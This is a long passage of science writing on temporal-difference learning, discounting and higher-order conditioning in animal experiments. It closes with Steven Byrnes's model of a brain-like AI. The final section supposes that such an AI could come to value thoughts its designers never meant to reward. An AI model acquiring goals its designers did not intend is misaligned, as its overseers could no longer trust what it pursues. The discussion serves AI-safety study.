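Animals can learn across much longer delays than these. Psychologists measure this with the *delay-of-reinforcement gradient*, the rate at which learning weakens as the reward comes later. Tripp and Wickens (2024), in *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD*, report that with natural rewards and no added cues, a reward must be delayed by tens of seconds before its effect halves. The delay also depends on the task. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, licking and lever pressing typically allow delays of 1 to 3 seconds,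 while learning to approach a place allows 10 to 60 seconds.

A trace of the kind found in the striatum can't cover such delays alone. If it halved every second, less than 0.1% would remain after 10 seconds, and about a billionth after 30.

Tripp and Wickens attribute the difference to the dopamine response moving to earlier predictors. Once a cue shortly before the reward has gained value, it triggers dopamine release in time to strengthen connections that were active a second or two earlier. The trace only has to last from one predictor to the next. Even without an obvious cue, the animal's own movements or the passing of time can serve as predictors. This is bootstrapping with a short trace, and it has no fixed limit on how far back learning can extend, because each new predictor can support learning about an earlier one.

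Two observations fit this explanation. In an older experiment, the reward was direct stimulation of dopamine neurons, without the sights, sounds and tastes that normally announce a reward. A one-second delay was then enough to weaken learning. The second observation concerns the spontaneously hypertensive rat, a strain less inclined than others to approach cues for reward. If its dopamine response fails to move fully to the cue, as Tripp and Wickens propose, delays should impair its learning more than they do in other rats, and experiments have found this. This support is weaker than the stimulation experiment because the strain differs from other rats in many ways.

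Longer traces may also contribute. The windows in the cortex and hippocampus are longer than the striatum's, and an animal could keep an event active in working memory until the reward comes. We can't tell from behaviour alone how much of a 30-second delay each mechanism covers. An experimenter could separate them, for example, by making an intermediate cue worthless before the animal first meets the earlier one. A long trace would still connect the earlier cue to the reward, but a short trace with bootstrapping would not, because the intermediate cue would have no value to pass back.

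## Discounting: how value shrinks with distance from reward

In a learner that stores a separate value for each state, the value an event ends up with depends on the size of the reward, its probability and the discount factor γ. A long trace or a chain of cues can connect the event to a much later reward, but neither determines that value.

### The value left after k steps

A value stops changing, on average, once the TD error averages zero. For a state that brings no reward itself, this happens when V(now) = γV(next). Suppose a reward r arrives in the last state of a trial. That state is worth r, the state before it is worth γr, the one before that γ²r, and a precursor k steps before the reward settles at

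V = γ^k r

If the reward follows only with probability p, the precursor settles at pγ^k r. (Here k counts steps of delay. In the three-state example the reward arrives on leaving the late wait, so k is 0 for the late wait and 2 for the light, which is worth 0.81 when γ is 0.9. The coin rule counted updates, and there is always one more of those.)

| γ | Left after 10 steps | Left after 100 steps | Half-life | Effective horizon |
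|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | 6.6 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.98 | 82% | 13% | 34 steps | 50 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 steps | 1,000 steps |

The half-life is the delay that halves a reward's contribution. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1−γ), which is also the discounted value of a reward of 1 at every step forever, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Nearly two-thirds of that total comes from rewards within the horizon. A single reward at the horizon still keeps more than a third of its value, and a large enough reward can still matter from well beyond it. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 40,000 a hundred steps away is worth slightly more than a reward of 1 now.

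In such a learner, more training makes up for a low λ but not for a low γ. But if γ is above zero, discounting never reduces a reward's contribution to zero or changes its sign. A state whose only future reward is positive keeps a small positive value at any distance from it. That value can decide between two otherwise equal options if the learner always picks the higher value.

### Estimates from dopamine neurons

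Nobody knows how long the brain's time steps are, so researchers state the brain's discount factor, γ, per second. A γ of 0.9 per second corresponds to about 0.99 per tenth of a second.

Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at 0.53 per second by fitting a model to the firing of dopamine neurons during all seven patterns of D1 stimulation, including ramps. They compared this with 0.56 from Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, and with about 0.9 from a study led by Margarida Sousa. A cue 3 seconds before a reward would keep 15% of the reward's value at 0.53 and 73% at 0.9. A cue a minute before the reward would keep far less than a billionth at 0.53 and 0.2% at 0.9.

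Masset's team trained eight mice with four odours, each followed by water after a different delay: 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. A green screen came on 1.25 seconds before the odour to signal the start of the trial, so that the neurons' response to the odour would mainly reflect the value of the water and not surprise that a trial had begun.

The average response of 50 dopamine neurons was smaller when the odour signalled a longer delay, as discounting predicts. Individual neurons differed greatly. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay increased. The discount factors (γ) fitted to each neuron averaged 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At the longest delay, a γ one standard deviation below the mean (0.35) leaves 0.005% of the reward's value, and a γ one standard deviation above it (0.77) leaves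 about 9%.

In another task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past at a steady speed and received a reward after 7.35 seconds. Of 90 dopamine neurons, 53 fired more and more in the last seconds of the approach and 32 fired less and less. Different discount factors can explain both patterns. If value grows by 25% at each step towards the reward, the TD error is zero with γ at 0.8, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The error is 12.5% of the current value with γ at 0.9 and −12.5% with γ at 0.7, so as value grows, the error rises in the first case and falls in the second.

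The discount factors estimated in the corridor task averaged 0.42. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks on the same day, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that the discount factor depends partly on the neuron and not only on the task, although the correlation is only moderate.

*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa et al., 2025) also found that discount factors varied between neurons. Mice smelled odours that predicted rewards of different sizes or with different delays (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025). The delays ran up to 6 seconds, and the supplement lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice. Five neurons had estimated discount factors clearly above 1, which would mean that a reward gained value by being further away. The team suspected that it had tested too few delays, since three of the five neurons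 had no trials with an immediate reward. When the researchers filled in a substitute for the missing response, the estimates no longer differed significantly from 1.

When the team removed the longest delay, the neurons' discount factors fell, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test). When it removed the shortest, they did not clearly rise. Sousa (2024), in the doctoral thesis behind the study, argues that a limited number of neurons would carry the most information if their discount factors matched the delays an animal meets. She suggests that something similar may explain why marmoset monkeys, which feed on slowly oozing tree gum, waited longer for food in an experiment than tamarin monkeys, which mainly hunt insects.

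If discount factors adapt in this way, each estimate is specific to its task, and a task with delays of hours might produce a much higher one. But adaptation does not easily explain the gap between 0.56 and 0.9, because Masset's mice had the longer maximum delay and the lower estimate.

### Many discount rates at once

People and animals clearly act for the sake of outcomes more than a minute away. People book dentist appointments, for example, to avoid future toothaches. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, such outcomes would carry almost no weight. A toothache this time tomorrow would have to be worse than one felt now by a factor with almost 4,000 digits to matter as much.

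Part of the answer may be that choices do not follow an exponential curve. Psychologists find that people, monkeys, rodents and pigeons tend to discount *hyperbolically*, so the value of a reward r after a delay D is close to r/(1 + κD), where the constant κ (kappa) measures impatience. This curve drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

Preferences can therefore reverse as time passes. With κ at 0.1 per day, 100 pounds in 15 days is worth 40 pounds now, less than 50 pounds paid today. If both payments are 30 days further off, the smaller is worth 12.50 pounds and the larger about 18.20, so the larger is now worth more. Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal, because the extra delay multiplies both values by the same factor.

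Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, combined many small TD learners, each discounting exponentially with its own γ, into a model that discounts hyperbolically overall. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ^D is 1/(1 + D). At D = 60 seconds, 1.6% of the value remains, compared with practically nothing for a single learner with a γ of 0.5.

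Almost all of that 1.6% comes from the learners with the highest γ, and half comes from the 1% with a γ above about 0.989. How far a mixture's value extends from the reward therefore depends on these learners, but the experiments provide little information about them. Over 9.4 seconds, a response falls by 9% if γ is 0.99 and by 1% if γ is 0.999, a difference that noise in the recordings could easily hide. Neurons with a high γ may also be more common in some brain regions than in others. According to *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, dopamine signals in rats have longer horizons in the ventral striatum than in the dorsolateral striatum.

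Using several discount factors also preserves information that a single factor would lose. With γ at 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 2 after two seconds are both worth 0.5. A second predictor with γ at 0.9 gives them values of 0.9 and 1.62, so the two predictions together reveal both the size of a reward and its delay. Masset and colleagues used this principle to estimate roughly when the water was due from the neurons' responses to an odour. If the brain could also recover this timing, it could weigh future rewards by any curve that suited the situation.

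Researchers still dispute whether single neurons discount exponentially. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes an experiment in which Kobayashi and Schultz found that monkeys' dopamine responses to cues fell roughly hyperbolically with delay, at a rate similar to that in the same animal's choices. In Masset and colleagues' data, an exponential curve fitted better. They suspect that the earlier result depended on using unannounced rewards for the point at zero delay, because such rewards produce large responses that partly reflect surprise. In their own study, the neurons' discount factors did not correlate with the mice's licking, so the idea that a mixture of neurons produces hyperbolic choices remains a proposal.

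Such a curve might also be sensible when the risk of losing a reward is unknown. Sousa uses the example of a squirrel that buries an acorn. The squirrel may forget the place, or a rival or a fungus may get there first. If the risk of loss is known to be 10% a week, the chance of recovering the acorn shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each week, and exponential discounting is correct. If the squirrel does not know the risk, an acorn that has survived ten weeks is probably in a safe place, so it is less likely to be lost in the eleventh week than it was in the first. Averaging over the possible risks gives a curve that flattens with time, as a hyperbola does.

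### Events, cues and thoughts

The horizon would also be longer if the brain discounted per event rather than per second. A traveller might spend two hours getting to a concert, but the train journey, walk and queue would count as only three events. With γ at 0.9 per event, the discounted value at the start of the trip would be 73% of the concert's value.

*Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* describes a possible case of discounting by trial rather than by second. Monkeys searched for a rewarded choice over several trials and then repeated it. One neuron's responses to the start of each trial fitted the value of rewards over several coming trials, with a γ of 0.66 per trial. If a trial took five seconds, a γ of 0.56 per second would have left only 6% of a reward's value after one trial. But a γ of 0.92 per second would have left 66%, so the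 fit does not show that trials were the unit. Masset's experiment is evidence against discounting by external events alone, because responses still fell as the delay grew even though every trial had the same sequence of screen, odour and water.

Intermediate cues do not offset discounting unless they bring some reward of their own, as a pleasant smell of cooking does. Suppose γ is 0.9 per second and a light comes on 3 seconds before a reward worth 1. The light is worth 0.73, and a state 57 seconds before the light is worth 0.73 × 0.9^57. This equals 0.9^60, the value the state would have without the light. Cues do make it possible to learn across a long delay with a short trace, as Tripp and Wickens proposed.

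Thoughts, by contrast, can skip the time before an event, so a person can explicitly plan as far ahead as they can imagine. Someone who imagines tomorrow's toothache has in mind a situation close to the pain, even though the pain is a day away. If the value of that imagined situation guides the decision, the 86,400 seconds in between have no effect unless the person takes them into account.

A thought can also stay in mind throughout a delay. A baker may be thinking of the finished loaf from the first kneading to the first slice. In the simple model, the learner then has one state for the whole period, and the last moment before the reward updates the value of the first. Earlier, a three-step wait treated as one state settled at 0.83 with γ at 0.9. The general result, for a state that lasts from D steps before the reward until the reward arrives, is

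V = r/[1 + (1 − γ)D]

This is a hyperbola, although the learner has one γ and discounts exponentially at every step. If γ is 0.9 per second and the delay is an hour, the thought keeps 0.3% of the reward's value. If each second had its own state instead, the first state would keep about 1 part in 10^165. The formula assumes that nothing interrupts the thought and that no other feature affects the prediction, which is seldom true over a real hour. It still shows that how a learner represents a delay can affect value far more than the delay itself does.

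### Predicting the next reward instead of the sum

So far, value has meant a discounted sum of all future rewards. Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain's way of learning implies for AI safety, calls this textbook version *summation*. He thinks the brain comes closer to an alternative he calls the *switch*.

Both predictors learn by comparing each prediction with what comes a moment later. A summation predictor moves towards r + γV(next). A switch predictor moves towards r alone if a reward signal arrives at that moment, even a signal of zero, and towards V(next) alone if none does. Because a switch predictor doesn't multiply V(next) by γ, it settles at the average size of the next reward signal, whether that comes in a second or in a week.

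Suppose a walker gets a reward of 1 for stopping at a café after 10 steps and a reward of 5 for reaching a summit 20 steps later.

| Predictor | Value at the start | Value just after the café |
|---|---|---|
| Summation, no discounting | 6 | 5 |
| Summation, γ = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Switch | 1 | 5 |

Moving the summit a thousand steps further away would not change the last row. But until the walker has passed the café, the switch predictor gives the summit no weight. How far ahead it predicts depends on how often reward signals arrive. If every moment brings some small pleasure or discomfort, it predicts no further ahead than a summation predictor with γ = 0. If signals are rare, it can predict days ahead.

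A switch predictor also needs a signal that a reward is not coming, because its prediction stays the same when no signal arrives. In Byrnes's model, innate circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus eventually send this signal when a prediction has gone unfulfilled for too long.

Byrnes's main evidence is the everyday observation that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20, although the summed pain would be double. He grants that this is not decisive, since either predictor could behave like the other if the reward signal depended on the current prediction. Memories of pain may also differ from the predictions that guide behaviour beforehand. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two, and allows for discounting in either.

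Over a few seconds, the dopamine recordings fit discounted summation better than a switch predictor. In a task cited by Schultz that gave several rewards in succession, the responses were largest in the middle of the sequence, where the discounted sum of future reward was highest. A switch predictor would have followed only the next outcome. Without discounting, a switch predictor would also have given the same value to all four of Masset's odours. But the recordings from monkeys included a neuron whose best-fitting γ was 0.00, so it reflected only the immediate reward. A switch predictor would do the same if the beep that announced "no reward" counted as a signal of zero. When only one reward lies ahead, a switch predictor with discounting gives the same values as discounted summation, so most conditioning experiments cannot distinguish the two.

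Whether the discount factor γ limits how far value can spread depends on which kind of learner is involved. In a summation learner with a new state for each moment, γ sets an upper bound on the value a distant precursor can inherit from a reward of a given size. In a switch learner without discounting, delay does not limit that value. In that case, a plan that reliably precedes a reward would have the reward's full value from the moment someone thought of it, provided that no other reward signal came first. Estimates of γ such as 0.56 per second come from experiments with odours and water a few seconds apart, so they are not enough to determine which learner describes a person with a plan.

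### What a short horizon costs

Some researchers have considered short horizons as a safety measure, but a learner with a low γ also makes worse plans. Suppose a program runs a machine and can skip its maintenance. Skipping gives a reward of 1 now and causes a breakdown with a reward of −3 fifteen steps later. With γ at 0.9, the value of skipping is 1 − 3 × 0.9^15, or +0.38, so the program skips. With γ at 0.98, the value is −1.22, so the program does the maintenance. The two choices are equally good at a γ of about 0.93. Discounting changes the sign of the total here, although it cannot change the sign of any single reward. More training at the lower γ would only strengthen the program's preference for the wrong choice.

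Giving distant rewards little weight can be an advantage when predictions about the distant future are poor. If a learner overestimates reward by 0.01 at every step, its values are too high by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 10 when γ is 0.999. Errors about what will happen also accumulate. A model that predicts each next state correctly 95% of the time has a 60% chance of being right about ten steps in a row, and a 0.6% chance of being right about a hundred. With γ at 0.999, the learner would still give the hundredth step 90% of full weight. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's limit on the error from shared features also grows with γ. At λ = 0 it equals the effective horizon, so it rises from 10 to 1,000 as γ goes from 0.9 to 0.999.

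In an earlier version of their paper, Masset and colleagues tested a related effect in a simulated maze with two forks. Most places gave a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5, and the right turn at each fork led to a guaranteed reward of 1. The learners had limited experience, so a few lucky random rewards could outweigh the guaranteed one. At the fork where the guaranteed reward was far away, learners with a low γ did little better than chance. Where it was close, they did better than learners with a high γ, whose values also included the random rewards further on. A system with the best single discount factor chose correctly 83% of the time. A system with two discount factors reached 94%, because it could work out how far away the guaranteed reward was and rely on whichever value suited that distance.

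The maze shows that a low γ helps when experience is scarce. This advantage should fade with more practice, as the randomness in the rewards averages out. The maze does not show a benefit when a model of the world is wrong. If the model is consistently wrong, more practice does not average out the mistake. A low γ reduces the harm if the mistake concerns the distant future, but offers little protection if it concerns the next few steps, which get the most weight.

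## How far learned value reaches in animals

In temporal-difference models, the discount factor determines how much value a distant cue should keep. Experimenters can also measure the reach of value directly by placing one or more cues before a reward and looking for the earliest one that an animal will still salivate at, approach or work for.

### Cues that never came before food

Suppose a rat has learned that a tone leads to food. An experimenter then turns on a lamp before the tone and gives no food on these trials. If the rat comes to respond to the lamp too, psychologists call this *second-order conditioning*. In *sensory preconditioning*, the experimenter reverses the order of training, first presenting the lamp before the tone and later teaching the rat that the tone leads to food. In both procedures, the rat responds to the lamp even though food has never followed it.

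For a TD learner, the order of training determines whether the lamp gains value. In second-order conditioning, the tone already has a value of, say, 1 when the lamp first precedes it. The error at the tone is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the lamp. This is *inherited value*, which the lamp has only because it predicts something else of value. In sensory preconditioning, both cues have a value of 0 when they occur together, so there is no error. The tone gains value later, but the lamp is absent by then, and an eligibility trace that lasts seconds can't connect it to training on another day. If the rat still looks for food when the lamp comes on, it has probably combined a memory of the lamp preceding the tone with a memory of the tone preceding food.

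Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, compared the two procedures in rats. Each rat heard a pair of sounds, one after the other, 12 times. Either before or after this stage, the rats also learned that the second sound led to sucrose pellets. The researchers then removed the food and gave the rats two levers, each turning on a different sound for two seconds. Animals will usually work for a cue even if the food it predicted has since made them ill, so the test measures the value of the cue itself.

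After second-order conditioning, the rats pressed about as much for the earlier sound as for the one that had led directly to sucrose. After sensory preconditioning, they pressed no more for the earlier sound than for a control sound, although they did look for food when they heard it. This fits TD learning, in which only second-order conditioning gives the earlier sound a *cached value*, which is stored from past learning and lets the animal act without working out the consequences again. It is also evidence against the idea that the later sound reminded the rats of the earlier one while they were eating, and so gave the earlier sound value even though it was absent. However, the rats did not work for a sound from which they seemed to infer food, as one might expect them to.

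Researchers can also repeat the tone without food after the rat has learned about the lamp. According to Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, this weakens the response to the lamp after sensory preconditioning but usually not after second-order conditioning. Making the food unpleasant has the same pattern of effects. The second-order result is what a cached value would produce, because the lamp's cached value changes only when the lamp itself comes on again.

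The distinction does not always hold. Weakening one cue can weaken the other even after second-order conditioning if the two cues come on together, or if both are sounds or both are lights. Seitz, Blaisdell and Sharpe (2021), in *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine*, add that some experiments with people reproduced the original result and others did not.

Inference can also lead an animal to a reward without any stored value to guide it. Seitz and colleagues describe pigeons searching for food in a grid of gravel-filled cups. The birds learned that one landmark always stood two cups to the left of another, and separately that food lay one cup below the right-hand landmark. They still found the food when only the left-hand landmark was present.

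### Suppressing and adding dopamine at a cue

If the dopamine response to a valued cue is a TD error, suppressing it should stop an animal from learning about whatever came before that cue. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference*, tested this in 16 rats that had learned to expect food after a visual cue. They then played one of two new sounds before the visual cue and gave no food. They used laser light to suppress the rats' dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds, starting half a second before the visual cue for one sound and at least two minutes after the trial had ended for the other.

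The rats later looked for food less after the sound that had been paired with suppression at the visual cue. The difference was modest (p = 0.03, which corresponds to a one-tailed test), but a separate group of rats gave the same result. Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, learned about both sounds.

Suppressing dopamine could instead have worked by removing the visual cue's prediction of food. Maes and colleagues tested this with blocking, presenting a new sound together with the visual cue. If the dopamine response carried the prediction, suppressing it would make the food surprising again, and the rats would learn about the sound. They learned little about it, whether or not the researchers suppressed dopamine at the cue. The dopamine response therefore seems to act as a prediction error and not as the prediction itself.

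Jeong and colleagues' mice learned about the first of two cues despite similar suppression, but they still received sucrose at the end of each trial. Maes's rats got no food after the new sounds, so they had only the visual cue to learn from.

Dopamine may also teach an animal things other than value. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, first taught rats that one neutral cue came before another, cue X. They then presented a new sound, C, together with the earlier cue. Rats normally learn little about C because the earlier cue already predicts X. In eight rats, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons for one second each time X followed C. After the researchers later paired X with sucrose, these rats looked for food when they heard C, which suggests they had learned that X followed it.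 But they would not press a lever to hear C, although they would for X.

If the stimulation had acted as a TD error, it should have raised the value of C. The rats showed no sign of this, and too little training is not a very convincing explanation. C and X occurred together with stimulation only 8 times, whereas Campbell and colleagues trained their mice for up to 30 days. But a follow-up experiment with 12 pairings also found no sign of value, and in the 2017 study, 12 pairings with a naturally valued sound were enough to make rats press for the earlier sound.

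In the follow-up, rats given stimulation looked for food less after the earlier cue than rats given none. Sharpe and her co-workers attributed this to unusually strong learning, because 48 ordinary pairings reduce the response in the same way. But stimulation that disrupted learning would have had the same effect.

Recordings also suggest that dopamine neurons respond to more than cached value. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum used sensory preconditioning in 14 rats and recorded 52 probable dopamine neurons, identified by their firing patterns. The neurons responded more to the sound that had preceded the food cue than to a control sound, although neither sound had been followed by food. Neurons that distinguished more strongly between these two sounds also tended to distinguish more strongly between the food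 cue and its control (r = 0.63).

Sadacca and colleagues concluded that dopamine neurons use inferred value as well as cached value. Results from 2017 make this less certain, because rats would not press a lever to hear such a sound. The neurons might instead have signalled surprise about which event was coming next. Under either explanation, a dopamine response to an early cue does not prove that value has moved back to that cue one error at a time.

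### Second, third and fourth order

Ivan Pavlov discovered second-order conditioning and tried to extend it. In one second-order experiment he describes in *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927), a dog already salivated at the sound of a metronome because food had followed it. The experimenter showed the dog a black square for ten seconds, waited fifteen more, then started the metronome but gave no food. The square had no effect on salivation at first, but on its tenth presentation the dog produced five and a half drops of saliva before the metronome began.

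Pavlov could not use a second-order cue like the square to establish a third-order cue with food, but he could with electric shock. A touch on a dog's hind paw predicted the shock, the sound of bubbling water predicted the touch, and a tone predicted the bubbling. The dog reacted to all three, but more slowly and weakly the further the cue was from the shock. Many attempts to add a fourth cue failed.

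The main reason is probably the metronome's loss of value, rather than discounting. Each time the metronome followed the square, the square gained value from it, but the dog also learned that no food followed the metronome. The table shows this for a TD learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting.

| Pairings without food | Value of the metronome | Value of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
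| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The square's value never rises above 0.39. If the experimenter stops training at that peak and uses the square to train another cue in the same way, that cue peaks at 0.39 × 0.39, or 0.15, and the one after it at 0.06. Raising the learning rate to 0.5 helps only a little, because each new cue still peaks at half the value of the one before.

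This could also explain why Pavlov got further with shock. Suppose a dog responds visibly only to a cue whose value, good or bad, is larger than 0.1. If food is worth 0.5, a second-order cue peaks at 0.19 and a third-order cue at about 0.08, so the dog responds visibly to the second-order cue but not the third. If shock is twice as strong, the third-order cue peaks at 0.15 and the fourth-order cue at 0.06, so the dog responds visibly to the third-order cue but not the fourth. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the same rule can give a different number of orders for different outcomes.

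An experimenter can restore the metronome's value by mixing in trials with food. But the dog may then learn that food follows the metronome on its own and never follows it after the square. The square then signals that no food is coming, which psychologists call *conditioned inhibition*. In a learner that adds up the contributions of cues, the metronome would contribute +1 and a lingering memory of the square would contribute −1, so the two would cancel. Pavlov found that the square had to disappear at least ten seconds before the metronome started. A longer gap might have helped because it gave the memory of the square time to fade.

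Gostolupce and colleagues cite an experiment in rats in which 20 simultaneous pairings of a new cue with a trained one were enough to favour inhibition over second-order conditioning. After 100 pairings, the new cue had become an inhibitor even when it came before the trained cue. Second-order fear can appear after only four pairings, whereas some experiments with food used 40 pairings in rats or 100 in pigeons. Inhibition therefore often has more time to develop in experiments with food.

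In Pavlov's procedure the probability of reward, p, is zero, so the formula for a precursor's final value, pγ^k r, gives zero at any distance. The number of orders of conditioning he obtained therefore measures how much value a cue can gain before the next cue loses its own, not how far value could spread if food were still delivered.

### Chains that end in food

In a *chained schedule*, an animal always gets food after completing every stage. A pigeon might peck a key that is first red, then green, then white. In a fixed-interval chain, the first peck after a set time completes the stage. Completing the red or green stage only changes the key's colour, and completing the white stage brings food.

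Kelleher and Fry (1962), in *Stimulus functions in chained fixed-interval schedules*, trained pigeons on three-stage chains. When each stage had its own stimulus, the birds paused for long periods in the first stage, pecked slowly in the second and pecked faster and faster in the third. When a single stimulus stayed on throughout, their pecking sped up between food deliveries, without the long pause. The pigeons had to do the same things for food in both cases, so the different stimuli must have caused the pauses. Lewis Gollub had studied five-stage chains in his doctoral research a few years earlier, and his pigeons pecked so little in the earliest stages that they barely kept the chain going.

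TD learning offers one explanation. Suppose each of three stages lasts 60 seconds, γ is 0.9 per second, and the pigeon treats each colour as one state.

| Colours | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different colour for each stage | 0.0025 | 0.019 | 0.145 |
| The same colour throughout | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

A colour that stays on throughout has the same value in the first stage as in the last. A colour that appears only in the first stage has a very low value because food never follows it soon. With five different colours, the value of the first would be only 0.00004. A pigeon might easily value preening or resting more than that, so it would put off pecking even though this delays the food.

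The pigeons sped up within a stage, so they must also have kept track of time, which this calculation ignores. When pigeons chose between two keys that led to equally long waits for food, they chose each about equally often, even when only one wait had separately signalled stages. By the values in the table, they should have preferred the wait without signals. Pauses early in a chain may therefore partly reflect what the pigeon expects in the next minute, based on the colour, and not how much it values the whole sequence.

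Value may reach the early stages of a chain even when animals respond weakly in them. *Contingency and Stimulus Change in Chained Schedules of Reinforcement* (1980) compared three-stage chains with a procedure in which the same kind of stimuli appeared in order but pecking in the first two stages had no effect. Pigeons pecked more in the middle stage when pecking brought on the next stimulus, so the next stimulus acted as a reward for pecking.

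In another experiment with three-stage chains, a delay between the first and second stages reduced pecking in the first stage by an average of 77% but had no consistent effect on the later stages. A delay after the second stage reduced pecking in that stage by 59% and had little effect on the others. Both delays postponed the food, so the position of the delay should have mattered much less if the pigeons had been working only for the food.

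The size of the final reward also affects earlier stages. In *Effects of reinforcer duration on responding in two-link chained interval schedules*, Lendenmann, Myers and Fantino (1982) gave five pigeons different lengths of access to grain after a two-stage chain. Longer access increased pecking in both stages, and pecking in the first stage was more sensitive to the length of access. Value passed back through the second stage would increase pecking in the first, but the simple formula does not predict the difference in sensitivity.

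### Working for tokens

Animals can work much longer for *tokens*, objects that they collect and later exchange for food. In the late 1950s, Roger Kelleher trained chimpanzees to press a lever for poker chips. Earning one chip could take more than a hundred presses, and the animals sometimes had to collect fifty chips before they could exchange them. A chimpanzee might therefore press more than 5,000 times before getting any food.

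If each press were one step and γ were 0.9, food 5,000 presses away would add almost nothing to the value of the first press. If each chip counted as one step, food fifty chips away would keep 0.5% of its value with γ at 0.9 and 36% with γ at 0.98. The formula can account for this much work only if γ per press is very close to 1 or the animal divides the task into larger steps.

Unlike the cues in Pavlov's experiments, chips stay with the animal until it exchanges them for food, so it can see its progress. The exchange also maintains their value, whereas Pavlov's metronome lost value each time it sounded without food.

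The chimpanzees paused for long periods early in a session, when they had few chips, much as pigeons pause early in a chain. The pauses became shorter when Kelleher gave the chimpanzees chips at the start. The animals had evidently been able to do the work all along, and the pauses depended partly on how far away the exchange seemed.

### Limits of the animal and of the procedure

Pavlov failed to get beyond third-order conditioning mostly because of his procedure, since withholding the outcome removes the value he was trying to pass on. The pauses in chained schedules also depend on the animal. The experimenter decides whether a separate stimulus marks the start of the chain, but how much that stimulus affects the pauses depends on the pigeon's discounting and on what else it could be doing.

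Some animals may not be capable of even second-order conditioning. *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* reports an experiment that found none in fruit-fly larvae. The larvae's simple nervous system could explain this result, but so could their short training, which consisted of three trials with an odour and sugar, then a single trial with that odour and a new one. Animals of the same species also differ. *Higher-Order Conditioning*, a 2021 review, quotes Pavlov's description of second-order responses as "in most cases very weak" and interprets it as a sign that some of his dogs showed them much more strongly than others.

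A limit could also come from how the brain computes prediction errors. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* models a brain in which the dopamine response is much weaker to a second-order cue and almost absent to a third-order one. Reward always came at the end of the simulated sequence, so missing rewards cannot explain the decline. A standard TD learner would lose value along the same sequence only through discounting. The paper also says higher-order conditioning is probably impossible to obtain in animals. That claim is too strong, since researchers have found second-order conditioning in many species.

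To look for a fixed limit in an animal, an experimenter would have to keep giving the reward, add new cues before the old ones and test whether the animal would work for the earliest. The experimenter would also have to vary the time between cues. If discounting sets the limit, the animal should work for the earliest cue of a longer series when the cues are one second apart than when they are ten seconds apart. If value can pass through only a fixed number of links, the spacing should make no difference.

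## From cues to thoughts: what gains value in a brain-like AI

The animals in these experiments learned about tones, lights and colours that an experimenter had arranged. People also seem to learn about their own thoughts. Someone who enjoys solving a puzzle may become fond of the puzzle and of the way of thinking that led to the solution. If TD learning works on thoughts as it does on cues, an AI that learned this way could come to value thoughts its designers never meant to reward.

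### Byrnes's model of the brain

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts life with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on circuits that genes largely determine.

The cortex builds a model of the world by predicting sensory input, and uses this model to produce *thoughts*. Byrnes uses "thought" to mean everything in a person's mind at a given moment, including what they are seeing, remembering and planning. The striatum and neighbouring areas contain many predictors that take the current thought as input. These might include one that predicts tears and another that predicts saliva. The most important predictor is a learned value function, which estimates the thought's value, or *valence* in Byrnes's terminology.

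The steering subsystem either keeps this estimate or replaces it with its own signal, based on evidence such as pain, warmth or taste. The replacement signal acts as the reward. A thought stays in mind and can control the muscles if its valence is positive. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it.

Byrnes gives the example of someone who feels cold and thinks of a sweater upstairs. Climbing the stairs takes thirty seconds and barely warms the person, and the reward comes only when the sweater is on. The person keeps going because the value function has learned from past experience with sweaters, and the steering subsystem receives no evidence against the value function's estimate.

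In a brain-like AI, programmers would write the steering part, including the reward function. The AI would learn its world-model and values.

### What neuroscience supports

Some of this is well supported. Dopamine responses resemble TD errors, and circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem help control hunger, pain and other basic drives. Recordings from the hippocampus also suggest that rats at a fork in a maze imagine one route and then the other, which fits the idea of comparing thoughts one at a time.

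Scientists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes's account of his 2026 revisions, lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who think it does. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think instead that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised abilities. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's two-part division as a "remarkable synthesis", but its author was already sympathetic, having proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain.

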